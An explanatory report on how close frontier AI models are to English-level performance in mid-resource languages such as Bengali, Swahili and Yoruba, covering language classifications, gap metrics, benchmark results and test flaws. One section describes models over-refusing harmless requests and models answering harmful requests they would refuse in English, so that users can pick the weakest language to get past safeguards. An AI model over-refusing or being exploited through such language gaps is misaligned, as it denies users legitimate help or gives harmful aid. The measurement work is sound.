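# When frontier AI models will reach parity in mid-resource languages

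## What would count as parity in a mid-resource language?

Large language models learn to write from very large collections of text, in which English is the most common language. For years the models worked best in English. In Bengali or Swahili they knew less, wrote worse, and more often answered harmful requests that they would have refused in English. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, have since closed much of that gap. How much remains depends on which languages one counts and what one measures.

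A mid-resource language has at least tens of millions of speakers but far less digital text than English. A model reaches parity in such a language when any shortfall from its performance in English is within measurement error or too small to matter in use. Parity is specific to a task, so a model can have it for exam questions but not for writing a letter to a landlord.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection, which is how it acquires its languages and most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers adjust the model with examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. *The BELEBELE Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical one, with the same 900 four-choice reading questions in 122 language variants. A model's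 score is the share of questions it gets right, and random guessing earns about 25 percent.

### How researchers sort languages

The most common scheme for grouping languages by available data comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts languages into six groups, using the number of labelled datasets each has in two research catalogues and its number of Wikipedia pages. Labelled datasets are text or speech to which people have added answers, translations or other notes, and the Wikipedia count is a stand-in for the amount of unlabelled text.

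| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Telugu |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Swahili, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Bengali, Indonesian |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Vietnamese, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

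Many later papers group the six classes into three. *Aya Dataset* (2024), for instance, calls classes 0 to 2 low-resource, class 3 mid-resource, and classes 4 and 5 high-resource.

The scheme has aged badly in one respect. It counts each dataset as one unit whatever its size, and labelled datasets mattered more in 2020 than they do for models that learn mainly from unlabelled text. As a result, it places some languages oddly. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) summarises the scheme and lists Telugu, which has 96 million speakers, in class 1, below Irish and Zulu. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) ranks its languages by the same resource list, which puts Telugu below Wolof and Serbian above Russian. That order is not a credible measure of how much Russian text a language model was trained on.

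A second approach classifies languages by their share of web text. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a well-known safety test consisting of harmful requests in English and nine other languages. The paper sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in pretraining most models. Languages with more than 1 percent were high-resource, those with 0.1 to 1 percent were medium-resource, and the rest were low-resource. By that rule, Korean is medium-resource and Bengali is low-resource, though Bengali has more than three times as many speakers. Vietnamese is high-resource, in the same tier as German. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) kept the same tiers when it ran MultiJail on models from 2025 and 2026, even though the tiers were based on older web data.

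Estimates of each language's share of the web are unreliable. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that English accounts for 49.5 percent of websites, while OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) puts it at 22 percent of pages on the million most visited sites.

Other papers draw the line to suit their experiments. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) uses only two tiers and puts Hindi in the lower one, together with Yoruba. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) classifies Vietnamese and Thai as low-resource but Indonesian as high-resource. *IndicTrans2* (2023), a project on translation for Indian languages, cites the classes of Joshi and colleagues but lists Bengali as class 5 instead of class 3.

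*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found little agreement on its meaning. Some papers used it for a shortage of data, others for a shortage of speakers, trained linguists, software or money. Those that used it for data most often meant labelled data and only rarely online text, the kind of data that matters most for pretraining. As a result, according to the review, nobody can say when a language stops being low-resource.

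The classes are still useful as a rough guide. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) had five models read the same articles in different languages and answer the same questions. Across 16 languages, the losses relative to English tended to be larger in the lower classes. The correlation was moderate (−0.59), and there were striking exceptions. For example, Swahili, in class 2, had a smaller loss than Portuguese, the high-resource comparison.

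Papers group languages into tiers differently, so their averages for "low-resource languages" are hard to compare. The gap can seem to close between two papers because the second moved Bengali up a tier, so tracking individual languages is safer.

### Ten languages, and which of them are borderline

The table below lists ten useful cases, all languages with large speaker populations. The speaker numbers are estimates for 2026 and include second-language speakers. The fourth column gives the web-share tier from Deng and colleagues, and the last column gives a label from another paper that conflicts with one of the two classifications before it. A dash marks a missing entry.

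| Language | Speakers (millions) | Class, 0 to 5 | Web-share tier | A conflicting label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 611 | 4 | medium | low in *Beyond the Final Layer* |
| Bengali | 274 | 3 | low | class 5 in *IndicTrans2* |
| Urdu | 246 | 3 | low | class 5 in *IndicTrans2* |
| Vietnamese | 97 | 4 | high | low in *Blessing of Multilinguality* |
| Telugu | 96 | 1 | low | class 4 in *IndicTrans2* |
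| Swahili | 95 | 2 | low | – |
| Tamil | 86 | 3 | low | class 4 in *IndicTrans2* |
| Thai | 71 | 3 | medium | low in *Blessing of Multilinguality* |
| Javanese | 69 | – | low | – |
| Yoruba | 53 | 2 | – | – |

Bengali, Urdu, Tamil, Telugu, Thai and Swahili are clearly mid-resource languages. Hindi and Vietnamese are borderline high-resource. Both have a good deal of text and active research communities, so parity in Hindi is weak evidence for parity in Telugu. Yoruba and Javanese are borderline low-resource. They have many speakers but little text for their size, and many Javanese speakers do much of their writing in Indonesian.

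Speaker numbers also need care. Only about 4 million of the 95 million Swahili speakers grew up with the language, and Joshi and colleagues used a figure of 18 million. Not everyone uses the standard form of a language, either. People often type Hindi, Urdu and Bengali in Latin letters, so Bandarkar and colleagues tested those spellings separately. Dialects mostly go untested, and *Global MMLU* (2024), a translated exam in 42 languages, acknowledges this gap in its own coverage. A high score in standard Bengali doesn't show how well a model handles the Bengali of Chittagong.

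### Four ways to measure a gap

Take an invented model that answers 95 percent of an exam correctly in English and 92 percent in Bengali.

The simplest measure is the difference between the English score of 95 and the Bengali score of 92, which is 3 points. The relative score is the Bengali score divided by the English one, or 96.8 percent. The model gets 8 percent of answers wrong in Bengali and 5 percent in English, so the ratio of error rates is 1.6, and a Bengali user gets 60 percent more wrong answers. The last measure is lag, the number of months between the best model of the day first scoring 92 in English and a model scoring 92 in Bengali. If the first happened in January and the second in September, Bengali is eight months behind.

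All four descriptions are of the same result, but a reader who saw only the second would call it near parity, while one who saw only the third would not. Real papers have the same ambiguity. Da Silva and Eicher report an average loss of 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, which sounds small but is about 17 percent of the English score of 0.456.

The choice matters even more for trends. Suppose an earlier model had scored 70 in English and 50 in Bengali. Its relative score was 71 percent, so the rise to 97 makes the gap appear nearly closed. But its error ratio was 50/30, or 1.67, and that has barely changed. The relative score rose partly because of ceiling compression, in which the differences between scores shrink as they all approach the maximum, whether or not the model handles the two languages more equally.

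Both readings are valid. Someone who asks a hundred questions in Bengali now gets 3 more wrong answers than an English speaker would, down from 20 more with the earlier model, which is a real gain. The gap in percentage points is probably the better guide for everyday questions, but the error ratio is better where failures are rare and serious, as with medical doses or dangerous requests.

The ratio, however, becomes unstable when scores are near 100 percent. If a model scores 99.5 percent in English and 99 percent in Bengali, the ratio is 2, but on a 900-question test that means about nine wrong answers in Bengali and four or five in English. A few badly translated questions could account for the whole difference.

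Guessing inflates the relative score, slightly near the ceiling but substantially for weak models. On a test with four options, a model that knows no Bengali still scores about 25, which is 26 percent of an English score of 95. Subtracting 25 points from both scores in the example lowers the relative score from 96.8 percent to 95.7 percent (67/70).

A gap between two scores can also be due to chance. If the scores are treated as independent samples, the margin of error on a gap between 95 and 92 is about 2.3 points either way with 900 questions, and almost 5 points with 200. The same 3-point gap is probably real on the longer test but could be noise on the shorter one. Using the same questions in both languages usually narrows the margin somewhat. "Within measurement error" is therefore an easy standard to meet with a small test, so the number of questions matters when judging a claim of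 parity made on that basis.

Lag avoids some of this and is easy to grasp, but it depends on how fast English scores are rising. If they took six months to climb from 50 to 70, the earlier 20-point gap was a lag of six months. If the climb from 92 to 95 took a year, the later 3-point gap is a lag of twelve months, so the lag doubled even though the gap shrank.

### Parity at what, and for which model

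Most multilingual benchmarks test knowledge or reading with multiple-choice questions, so a model can score perfectly without writing a sentence in the language. A farmer who wants advice in Yoruba needs a model that can both understand the language and write it well. Da Silva and Eicher had their models answer in English whatever the language of the article, so that clumsy Swahili would not be mistaken for poor understanding. *MUG-Eval* (2025) tests text generation in 30 languages.

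Long tasks are harder still, because small weaknesses compound. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, one failure ruins it, and the model gets each step right 99 percent of the time in English and 98 percent in Tamil. If the steps are independent, it finishes about 60 percent of the English jobs and 36 percent of the Tamil ones. A one-point gap on a short test becomes a 24-point gap in finished jobs. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation understates how often they finish, but near-parity on exam questions still doesn't establish parity on longer work.

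A model could match its English performance on all of these measures and still behave less safely in another language, because of how it was trained. Deng and colleagues argued in 2023 that models learn their languages in pretraining, from text in many languages, while the later safety training had concentrated on English. On that account, a model could understand a request for a weapon in Javanese and still fail to refuse it. The usual measure is the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. A model that refuses 99 of 100 such requests in English and 97 in Urdu has a relative score of 98 percent, but its unsafe response rate is three times as high in Urdu. Averages over languages are also less reassuring for safety than for knowledge, because a person who wants a harmful answer can choose the language in which the model is weakest. A model can also look very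 safe in a language simply because it over-refuses, meaning that it refuses harmless requests too.

Finally, parity may hold for one model but not another. Published comparisons tend to feature a company's largest model, often with settings that let it work for longer on each question. Most people use a smaller model that is cheaper or free. If today's small model performs like the large model of a year ago, in Telugu as well as in English, then Telugu speakers get a given level of quality about a year after the published result. That pattern may well not hold in Telugu, because a small model can retain less of its pretraining data, and the losses are likely to show in the languages with the least text.

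## How fast has the gap closed on translated knowledge tests?

Most published figures on parity come from a single exam and its translations. The exam, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), dates from 2021 and has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions. They cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and virology. OpenAI later had professionals translate the test questions into 14 languages, a version usually called MMMLU. Global-MMLU extends the exam to 42 languages, including English. As *MMLU-ProX* points out, its translations come from a mix of professionals, volunteers and Google Translate, so their quality varies in ways that are hard to measure.

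Each translated version has the same roughly 14,000 questions, so when a model scores lower in Bengali than in English, the cause is the language, the translation or chance. Chance plays a small part with so many questions, and the margin of error on a gap is about half a point for a model that scores around 95.

The choice of languages is a bigger limitation. MMMLU includes Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, and Global-MMLU adds Telugu and Vietnamese. Neither includes Urdu, Tamil, Thai or Javanese, which have about 470 million speakers between them.

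### The starting point in 2023 and 2024

The early gaps were enormous in some languages and modest in others. For OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company worked with outside researchers to translate existing tests into five African languages. One was ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, mostly with four options. OpenAI reported these scores, in percent, on roughly 520 questions per language:

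| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.9 | 76.9 | 58.5 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 75.4 | 65.8 |

GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, scored not far above chance in Hausa and Yoruba. A year later, GPT-4o answered about two thirds of the Yoruba questions correctly. There was much less room to improve in Swahili, where GPT-4 trailed its English score by 6.2 points. GPT-4o trailed its own by 8.3, a change well within the margin of error. GPT-4o mini, the cheaper model of GPT-4o's generation, scored higher than GPT-4 in English but lower in Swahili.

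In *Model Card Claude 3*, Anthropic acknowledged that its models at the time also performed less strongly in low-resource languages.

### Anthropic's series, 2024 to 2026

The longest public series comes from *Multilingual support*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, which gives relative scores for the 14 languages of MMMLU. Anthropic updates the page as new models come out, so the table below combines the October 2025 version, which still listed the company's 2024 models, with the June and November 2026 versions. The table includes Spanish for comparison.

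| Model | Released | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | October 2024 | 96.9 | 89.3 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 97.6 | 94.2 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 98.1 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
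| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The gap, measured as 100 minus the relative score, fell over 25 months from 14.1 to 0.8 in Bengali, from 16.1 to 0.8 in Swahili and from 35.1 to 1.5 in Yoruba. Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is closer to its English score than the Spanish score of the best Claude model of 2025 was to that model's English score.

The pace was uneven. Hindi and Bengali made most of their progress by May 2025 and then stalled for the rest of that year. Yoruba gained only three points between February and September 2025, and a straight line through those two scores would have predicted parity in about 2029. Almost all of the remaining gap closed in the next 14 months. It's unclear whether that happened in one jump or several, because the newest models Anthropic listed in June 2026 were still those from October 2025.

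Ceiling compression probably explains only part of this. Anthropic's table omits the English scores, so comparing error rates requires assuming them. If the 2024 model scored 90 in English and Fable 5.2 scores 95, the older model made about 2.3 times as many errors in Bengali as in English, and the new one makes about 1.15 times as many. In Yoruba, the ratio fell from about 4.2 to 1.3. Ceiling compression alone would have left these ratios roughly unchanged. Questions with wrong answer keys complicate the comparison slightly because they count as errors in every language, which pulls the ratios towards 1.

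### What else changed between the first row and the last

The models in the table didn't all take the exam under the same conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote out some reasoning before each answer. The 2025 models used extended thinking, a mode in which a model reasons at greater length before answering. Fable 5.2 had its thinking set to maximum effort.

Longer thinking narrows the gap between languages. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports MMMLU scores at low, medium and high effort for two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b scored 79.6 in French, 71.5 in Bengali and 49.7 in Yoruba. At high effort, the same model scored 84.6, 80.9 and 62.4. The Bengali score rose from 90 to 96 percent of the French one, and the Yoruba score from 62 to 74 percent.

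The other results are for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *MMLU-ProX*, a harder translated exam with ten options per question, tested it with thinking off and on. Thinking raised its score by 3 points in English (71.8 to 74.9), 9 in Bengali (57.1 to 66.4) and 19 in Telugu (51.0 to 70.3).

These effects are about as large as the jump between Anthropic's models of October 2024 and February 2025, when Bengali rose by 6.5 points and Yoruba by 11.8. So thinking could account for most of that jump, and better knowledge of the languages for fairly little. The distinction hardly matters to someone who uses the model with thinking on. But thinking takes time and money, and the published scores probably overstate parity for people who use the same model without it.

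One plausible reason it helps is that a model can read a question in another language and reason in English. *Language Matters* (2025) tested this by starting the reasoning of several open-weight models in a chosen language and letting them continue. On Swahili MMLU questions, QwQ-32B scored 59.8 percent when its reasoning began in English and 23.8 percent, no better than guessing, when it began in Swahili. In Spanish, the choice made no difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored about the same in Swahili either way (61.1 and 62.2 percent), so the explanation doesn't fit every model.

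The test also changed. Scores up to 2025 are from MMMLU, while those from November 2026 are from Global-MMLU, which includes corrected translations. No model appears in both versions of the table, so the effect of the switch can't be measured directly. It probably doesn't explain most of the gain in Yoruba, though. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored only 87.0 in Yoruba on the new test at the same maximum effort. If the new test alone had closed the Yoruba gap, it should have closed it for Haiku too. The rise in Spanish from 98.2 to 99.8 is harder to interpret, because better translations could easily account for a difference of that size.

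Anthropic also excludes questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model left unanswered. These make up as much as 1.7 percent of the questions behind a score, which is more than Fable 5.2's gap in any of the 14 languages. In the worst case, if Fable 5.2 would have got every excluded Yoruba question wrong and no English questions were excluded, its relative score in Yoruba would be 96.8 instead of 98.5. The same calculation gives 97.5 for Bengali and Swahili. The actual effect is probably much smaller, because the filters are likely to block questions on the same subjects in every language, such as virology and computer security, and those exclusions would largely cancel out.

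The caveats make the size of the remaining gaps uncertain, but they don't change the broad result. On this test, Fable 5.2 would get about eight more questions wrong per thousand in Bengali or Swahili than in English, and about fourteen more in Yoruba. A difference of eight is too small to matter for most purposes, so the best Claude model has reached parity on translated knowledge questions in Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, and is close in Yoruba.

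### OpenAI, Google and the trouble with averages

OpenAI's results from 2025 follow a similar pattern. The table gives MMMLU scores at high effort, as plain percentages of correct answers. MMMLU has no English version, so French is the baseline.

| Model | Released | French | Hindi | Bengali | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 83.7 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 63.7 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 87.4 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 70.8 |
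| o3 | April 2025 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 62.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 50.1 |

In Bengali, o3 scored 97 percent of its French result, and so did Claude Opus 4 a month later. In Yoruba, o3 was at 86 percent and Opus 4 at 81. By spring 2025, two companies with separate training data had almost closed the gap in Hindi and Bengali, but a large gap remained in Yoruba.

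Telugu, Thai and Urdu, which are missing from MMMLU, seem to have been in about the same position as Bengali. In *MMLU-ProX*, Qwen3-235B with thinking on, one of the two best open-weight models in the study, scored 80.7 in English, 77.9 in Telugu, 77.8 in Bengali, 77.1 in Thai and 76.1 in Urdu. This is some reason to treat Bengali as a stand-in for the other three, at least for strong models. Swahili was lower, at 70.8. However, individual scores in the study are unreliable. GPT-4o scored eight points higher in Portuguese than in English, and DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight Chinese model, scored twelve points lower in Bengali than in Nepali. Neither result is believable as a measure of the model's ability in the language. Differences in how the models formatted their answers may explain them.

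For many recent models, the developers' main documents give only an average over all languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 94.0 percent on Global-MMLU across 42 languages, against 93.6 for Fable 5, 92.5 for Opus 5 and 89.0 for Sonnet 5, three models from earlier the same summer. These averages measure overall performance but are very weak evidence of parity, because a model could average 94.0 by scoring 95 in 38 languages and 84.5 in the other four, which would most likely be African languages.

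The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a shorter version of the exam on models from many developers. In its *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest average, at 93.2 percent, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 92.7 and Gemini 3 Pro at 92.2. All three date from between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, so Google reached the same range several months before Anthropic's summer models, though on a different selection of questions. Flash, the cheaper model, scored slightly higher without reasoning than Gemini 3 Pro did with reasoning set to high. At this level the average no longer separates strong models. Artificial Analysis also charts scores for 16 individual languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, and these scores are more useful for judging parity.

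A model's average score on a translated test can rise without the gap between languages closing. On MMMLU, Google DeepMind reports an average of 70.7 percent for its open-weight Gemma 3 27B and 88.4 percent for Gemma 4 31B, which came out about a year later. That is a gain of 17.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam in English, the same two models went from 67.6 to 85.2 percent, a gain of 17.6 points. Gemma got much better at exams in general, partly because Gemma 3 was tested without a thinking mode. The gap between languages may have narrowed as well, but the averages don't show whether it did.

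The same issue comes up outside exam knowledge. *Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of everyday common sense, written by hand by more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries. One part has questions written separately for each language, over half of which mention local foods, customs or other cultural details. The other part translates a common set of less culture-bound questions into 131 language varieties, so results can be compared directly. The best models did well on the test as a whole, but on the translated part their accuracy differed by as much as 68 percent between languages. Many of the 131 varieties have far fewer speakers than Bengali or Swahili, so this largest gap is weak evidence about mid-resource languages, but it shows that a model can do well overall and still fail almost completely in some languages.

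### How far cheap and open-weight models lag behind

Anthropic's small Haiku models are closer to what most people use, and their relative scores on the same tests have been much lower:

| Model | Available | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | late 2024 | 94.6 | 80.1 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 96.4 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
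| Claude Haiku 5.5 | by November 2026 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

In Hindi and Bengali, Haiku 5.5's relative scores are about the same as Opus 4's were in May 2025, a lag of up to 18 months. The true lag is probably longer, because Haiku 5.5 had the advantage of maximum effort and corrected translations. Similar relative scores mean that the two models perform about as evenly across languages, but not necessarily that they know the same amount.

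In Yoruba the lag is shorter. Haiku 5.5 is already well ahead of every large Claude model of 2025, so it trails the large models by less than 14 months. The lag is short because the large models were themselves weak in Yoruba until recently, not because the language is easier for small models. In points, the gap between the small model and the large ones is widest in Yoruba. The current figures are 98.5 for Fable 5.2, 96.3 for Opus 5.5, 93.6 for Sonnet 5.5 and 87.0 for Haiku 5.5. In Spanish, all four are between 98.1 and 99.8. If Haiku 5.5 scores 90 in English, it gets about 12 more answers wrong per hundred in Yoruba than in English.

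Haiku's history also suggests that extended thinking can only help so much. Haiku 4.5 had extended thinking and its predecessor did not. It scored 17.5 points higher than its predecessor in Bengali but only 6.6 points higher in Yoruba, where it still missed a large share of the questions it could answer in English. A model presumably has to understand a question before thinking longer can help. The big improvement in Yoruba, 34 points, came with Haiku 5.5.

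Open-weight models matter because local companies, universities and governments can run and adapt them without paying a foreign supplier for every question. The best ones seem to be roughly a year behind on these tests. Gemma 4 31B averaged 88.4 in April 2026, close to o3's April 2025 scores of between 87.8 and 91.2 in nine languages, including Hindi and Bengali, and 78.0 in Yoruba. Google DeepMind doesn't report Gemma's scores by language, so Gemma could be further behind in Yoruba.

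Below the top tier, the differences between open-weight models were still very large in 2025. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scored 71.5 in English on *MMLU-ProX*, while Meta's Llama 3.3, which is five times larger, scored 65.7. In Telugu, Phi-4 scored 24.1, about half of Llama's 47.9, so an organisation that chose between them by their English scores would have picked the weaker model for Telugu.

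The smallest models are improving too. Gemma 4 E4B, which Google designed for devices such as phones, averages 76.6 on MMMLU, six points more than the previous year's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The even smaller E2B averages 67.4, about what a large open-weight model scored in early 2025, and it can run without an internet connection.

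## How much of a measured gap comes from the test itself?

The best Claude model now scores about one percent lower in Bengali and Swahili than in English, and a gap that small could come entirely from faults in the test. Bad translations and careless scoring make a model look weaker in other languages than it is. But easy questions, leaked questions and questions about American life can hide a real weakness.

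### A French gap of 17.6 points that shrank to 1.2

The clearest case of an overstated gap comes from MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on it, using a prompt and scoring script from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both scored 97.6 percent in English. In French they scored 82.4 and 80.0, which is 15.2 and 17.6 points lower. Both did far better in Swahili (94.4 and 95.2) and Telugu (92.8 and 92.4). A shortage of training text can't explain why the models did worse in French than in Swahili and Telugu, so the researchers re-examined the test.

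Some questions changed meaning in translation. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60 percent of that. The German version discounts every glass after the first. For 16 glasses, the English price is 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64, while the German price is $5 + 15 × $3 = $50. The answer key is the same for every language, so a model that reads the German correctly is marked wrong.

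The scoring script also marked some correct answers wrong. It took the last number after the word for "answer", deleted any commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point. French can use a full stop to separate thousands, so the script read a correct answer of "2.000" as 2. Gemma 3 27B often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali numerals, which the script failed to match with the key. Better answer extraction alone raised its Bengali score from 45.2 to 86.4.

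Peter and colleagues also repaired the questions. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, and they repeated this or reworded the original until models could solve it. They also changed 22 of the English questions. According to *AdaMame* (2026), a paper on multilingual reasoning, the corrected test has up to 52 changed questions (20.8 percent) per language.

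The table shows how many points each model fell below its own English score, before and after all the corrections. A negative number means the model did better than in English.

| Model | French | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 → 1.2 | 3.2 → 0.4 | 2.4 → 1.2 | 5.2 → 0.0 | 3.6 → 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 → 0.8 | 7.2 → 0.8 | 3.2 → 0.4 | 4.8 → 0.4 | 2.0 → −0.4 |
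| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 → −0.4 | 3.2 → 0.4 | 5.6 → 1.2 | 5.2 → 1.2 | 4.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 → 2.0 | 53.2 → 8.8 | 12.0 → 8.4 | 12.8 → 6.4 | 8.0 → 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.2 → 2.0 | 15.2 → 4.8 | 22.0 → 18.4 | 9.2 → 1.6 | 5.6 → 4.0 |

The three strongest models have almost no gap left. GPT-5's remaining 1.2-point gap in French amounts to three questions. The two open-weight models still have real gaps, and gpt-oss-20b is very weak in Swahili.

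The repairs may have gone a little too far. A question got a new translation only if strong models had failed it, and the new version had to be one they could solve. This procedure would also have removed any real failures to understand Telugu. The new scoring script doesn't have this bias, and on its own it narrowed GPT-5's Telugu gap only from 5.2 points to 4.4, so the true gap was probably between 0 and 4.4. But the published examples are clear mistranslations, which suggests that most of the correction was justified.

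### Translation errors in other tests

Other translated tests share MGSM's problem. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied machine translations of MMLU and four other English tests into European languages. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with a translation error, after controlling for faults in the English original and for whether the model could solve the question in English. In one French item, the translation rendered the moral judgement "wrong" as "faux", which means "false". The errors changed scores more than they changed the ranking of models, since every model gets the same faulty questions. But they still distort measurements of parity with English, because the English version has no translation errors.

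Mid-resource languages probably have more of these errors than French does. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) turned school maths problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, which native speakers then corrected. They changed 7.6 percent of the French templates, 72.4 percent of the Swahili ones and 70.8 percent of the Yoruba ones, though some of those changes may have fixed clumsy wording rather than meaning. Native speakers working on *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements, also found poor Hindi translations in MMMLU, which was professionally translated.

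If 15 percent of the questions in a language contain an error, and a model's accuracy is 7 points lower on those questions as a result, the test will show a gap of about one point even if the model is equally capable in that language.

### Ceiling compression

A test can make a gap look smaller than it is when scores are near the top of the scale. Suppose a model's odds of a right answer in Bengali are half its odds in English on every test. If it scores 80 percent in English, its odds there are 4 to 1, so its odds in Bengali are 2 to 1, a score of 66.7 percent.

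| English score | Bengali score | Gap in points | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 67 |
| 80 | 66.7 | 13.3 | 83 |
| 95 | 90.5 | 4.5 | 95 |
| 99 | 98.0 | 1.0 | 99 |

The handicap is the same in every row, yet the relative score climbs from 67 to 99. Scores on real tests have risen in a similar way. Peter and colleagues note that the average score on MGSM was 55 percent for a leading model of 2022 and is above 90 percent for recent ones. They caution that tests with more headroom might still reveal large gaps. A model with a one-point gap on school maths could have a much wider gap on problems it solves only half the time, but it might not, because those problems may be hard for reasons unrelated to language.

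Wrong answer keys make the compression worse. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 gets 5 percent of the exam wrong in English and 5.8 percent wrong in Bengali, a ratio of about 1.15. If 4 percent of the keys are wrong and the model is marked wrong for correct answers to all of those questions in both languages, its real error rates are 1 percent and 1.8 percent. The ratio is then 1.8, close to the handicap in the table.

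### Leaked questions

Contamination means that a test's questions were in a model's training data, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of it in 13.8 percent of 513 sampled English MMLU questions, and estimated that it raised scores by 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area.

Memorised test answers can widen or narrow the measured gap, depending on whether the model can recall them in both languages. Suppose a model would score 85 in English and 75 in Bengali on new questions, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. If it can recall those answers only in English, it scores 88 and 75, and the gap grows from 10 points to 13. If it can recall them in both languages, it scores 88 and 80, and the gap shrinks to 8.

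Training a model on a translated copy of a test can raise its score on the English version. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, trained small open-weight models on translations of the MMLU test and then tested them in English. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 63.8 percent to 80.6 after training on the Spanish copy and to 68.1 after the Korean one. The usual checks, which look for memorised wording, missed nearly all of this contamination. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, found the same with Arabic copies, which raised Mistral 7B's English score from 57.7 to 69.0 percent.

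Both teams deliberately trained their models on the test, so the gains are probably larger than ordinary pretraining would produce. They also measured transfer into English, while parity depends mainly on transfer out of it. There is some evidence of transfer out of English too. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recalled memorised English text when prompted in other languages. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, studied a model whose training data included a translation test, and found that memorised sentences raised its scores even for language pairs absent from that data.

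MMLU and its translations have been public for years, so models seem more likely to have memorized answers in both English and the other language than in English alone. This contamination probably makes the gap look smaller. The size of the effect in frontier models is unknown because their developers don't publish the training data.

### Questions about the English-speaking world

Translating a question doesn't change its subject. For *Global MMLU*, annotators reviewed 2,850 of the English questions and marked 792 (28 percent) as culturally sensitive, meaning that the answer depends on knowing a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that need geographic knowledge, 84.9 percent concern North America or Europe. Only 4 percent of the cultural labels were for South Asia and 1.1 percent for Africa.

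A model that answers questions about US history in Bengali can use facts it probably learned from English text. A translated exam doesn't test whether the model also knows the inheritance law of Bangladesh. This omission makes the model look better than it is, since people who write in Bengali are the most likely to need that law.

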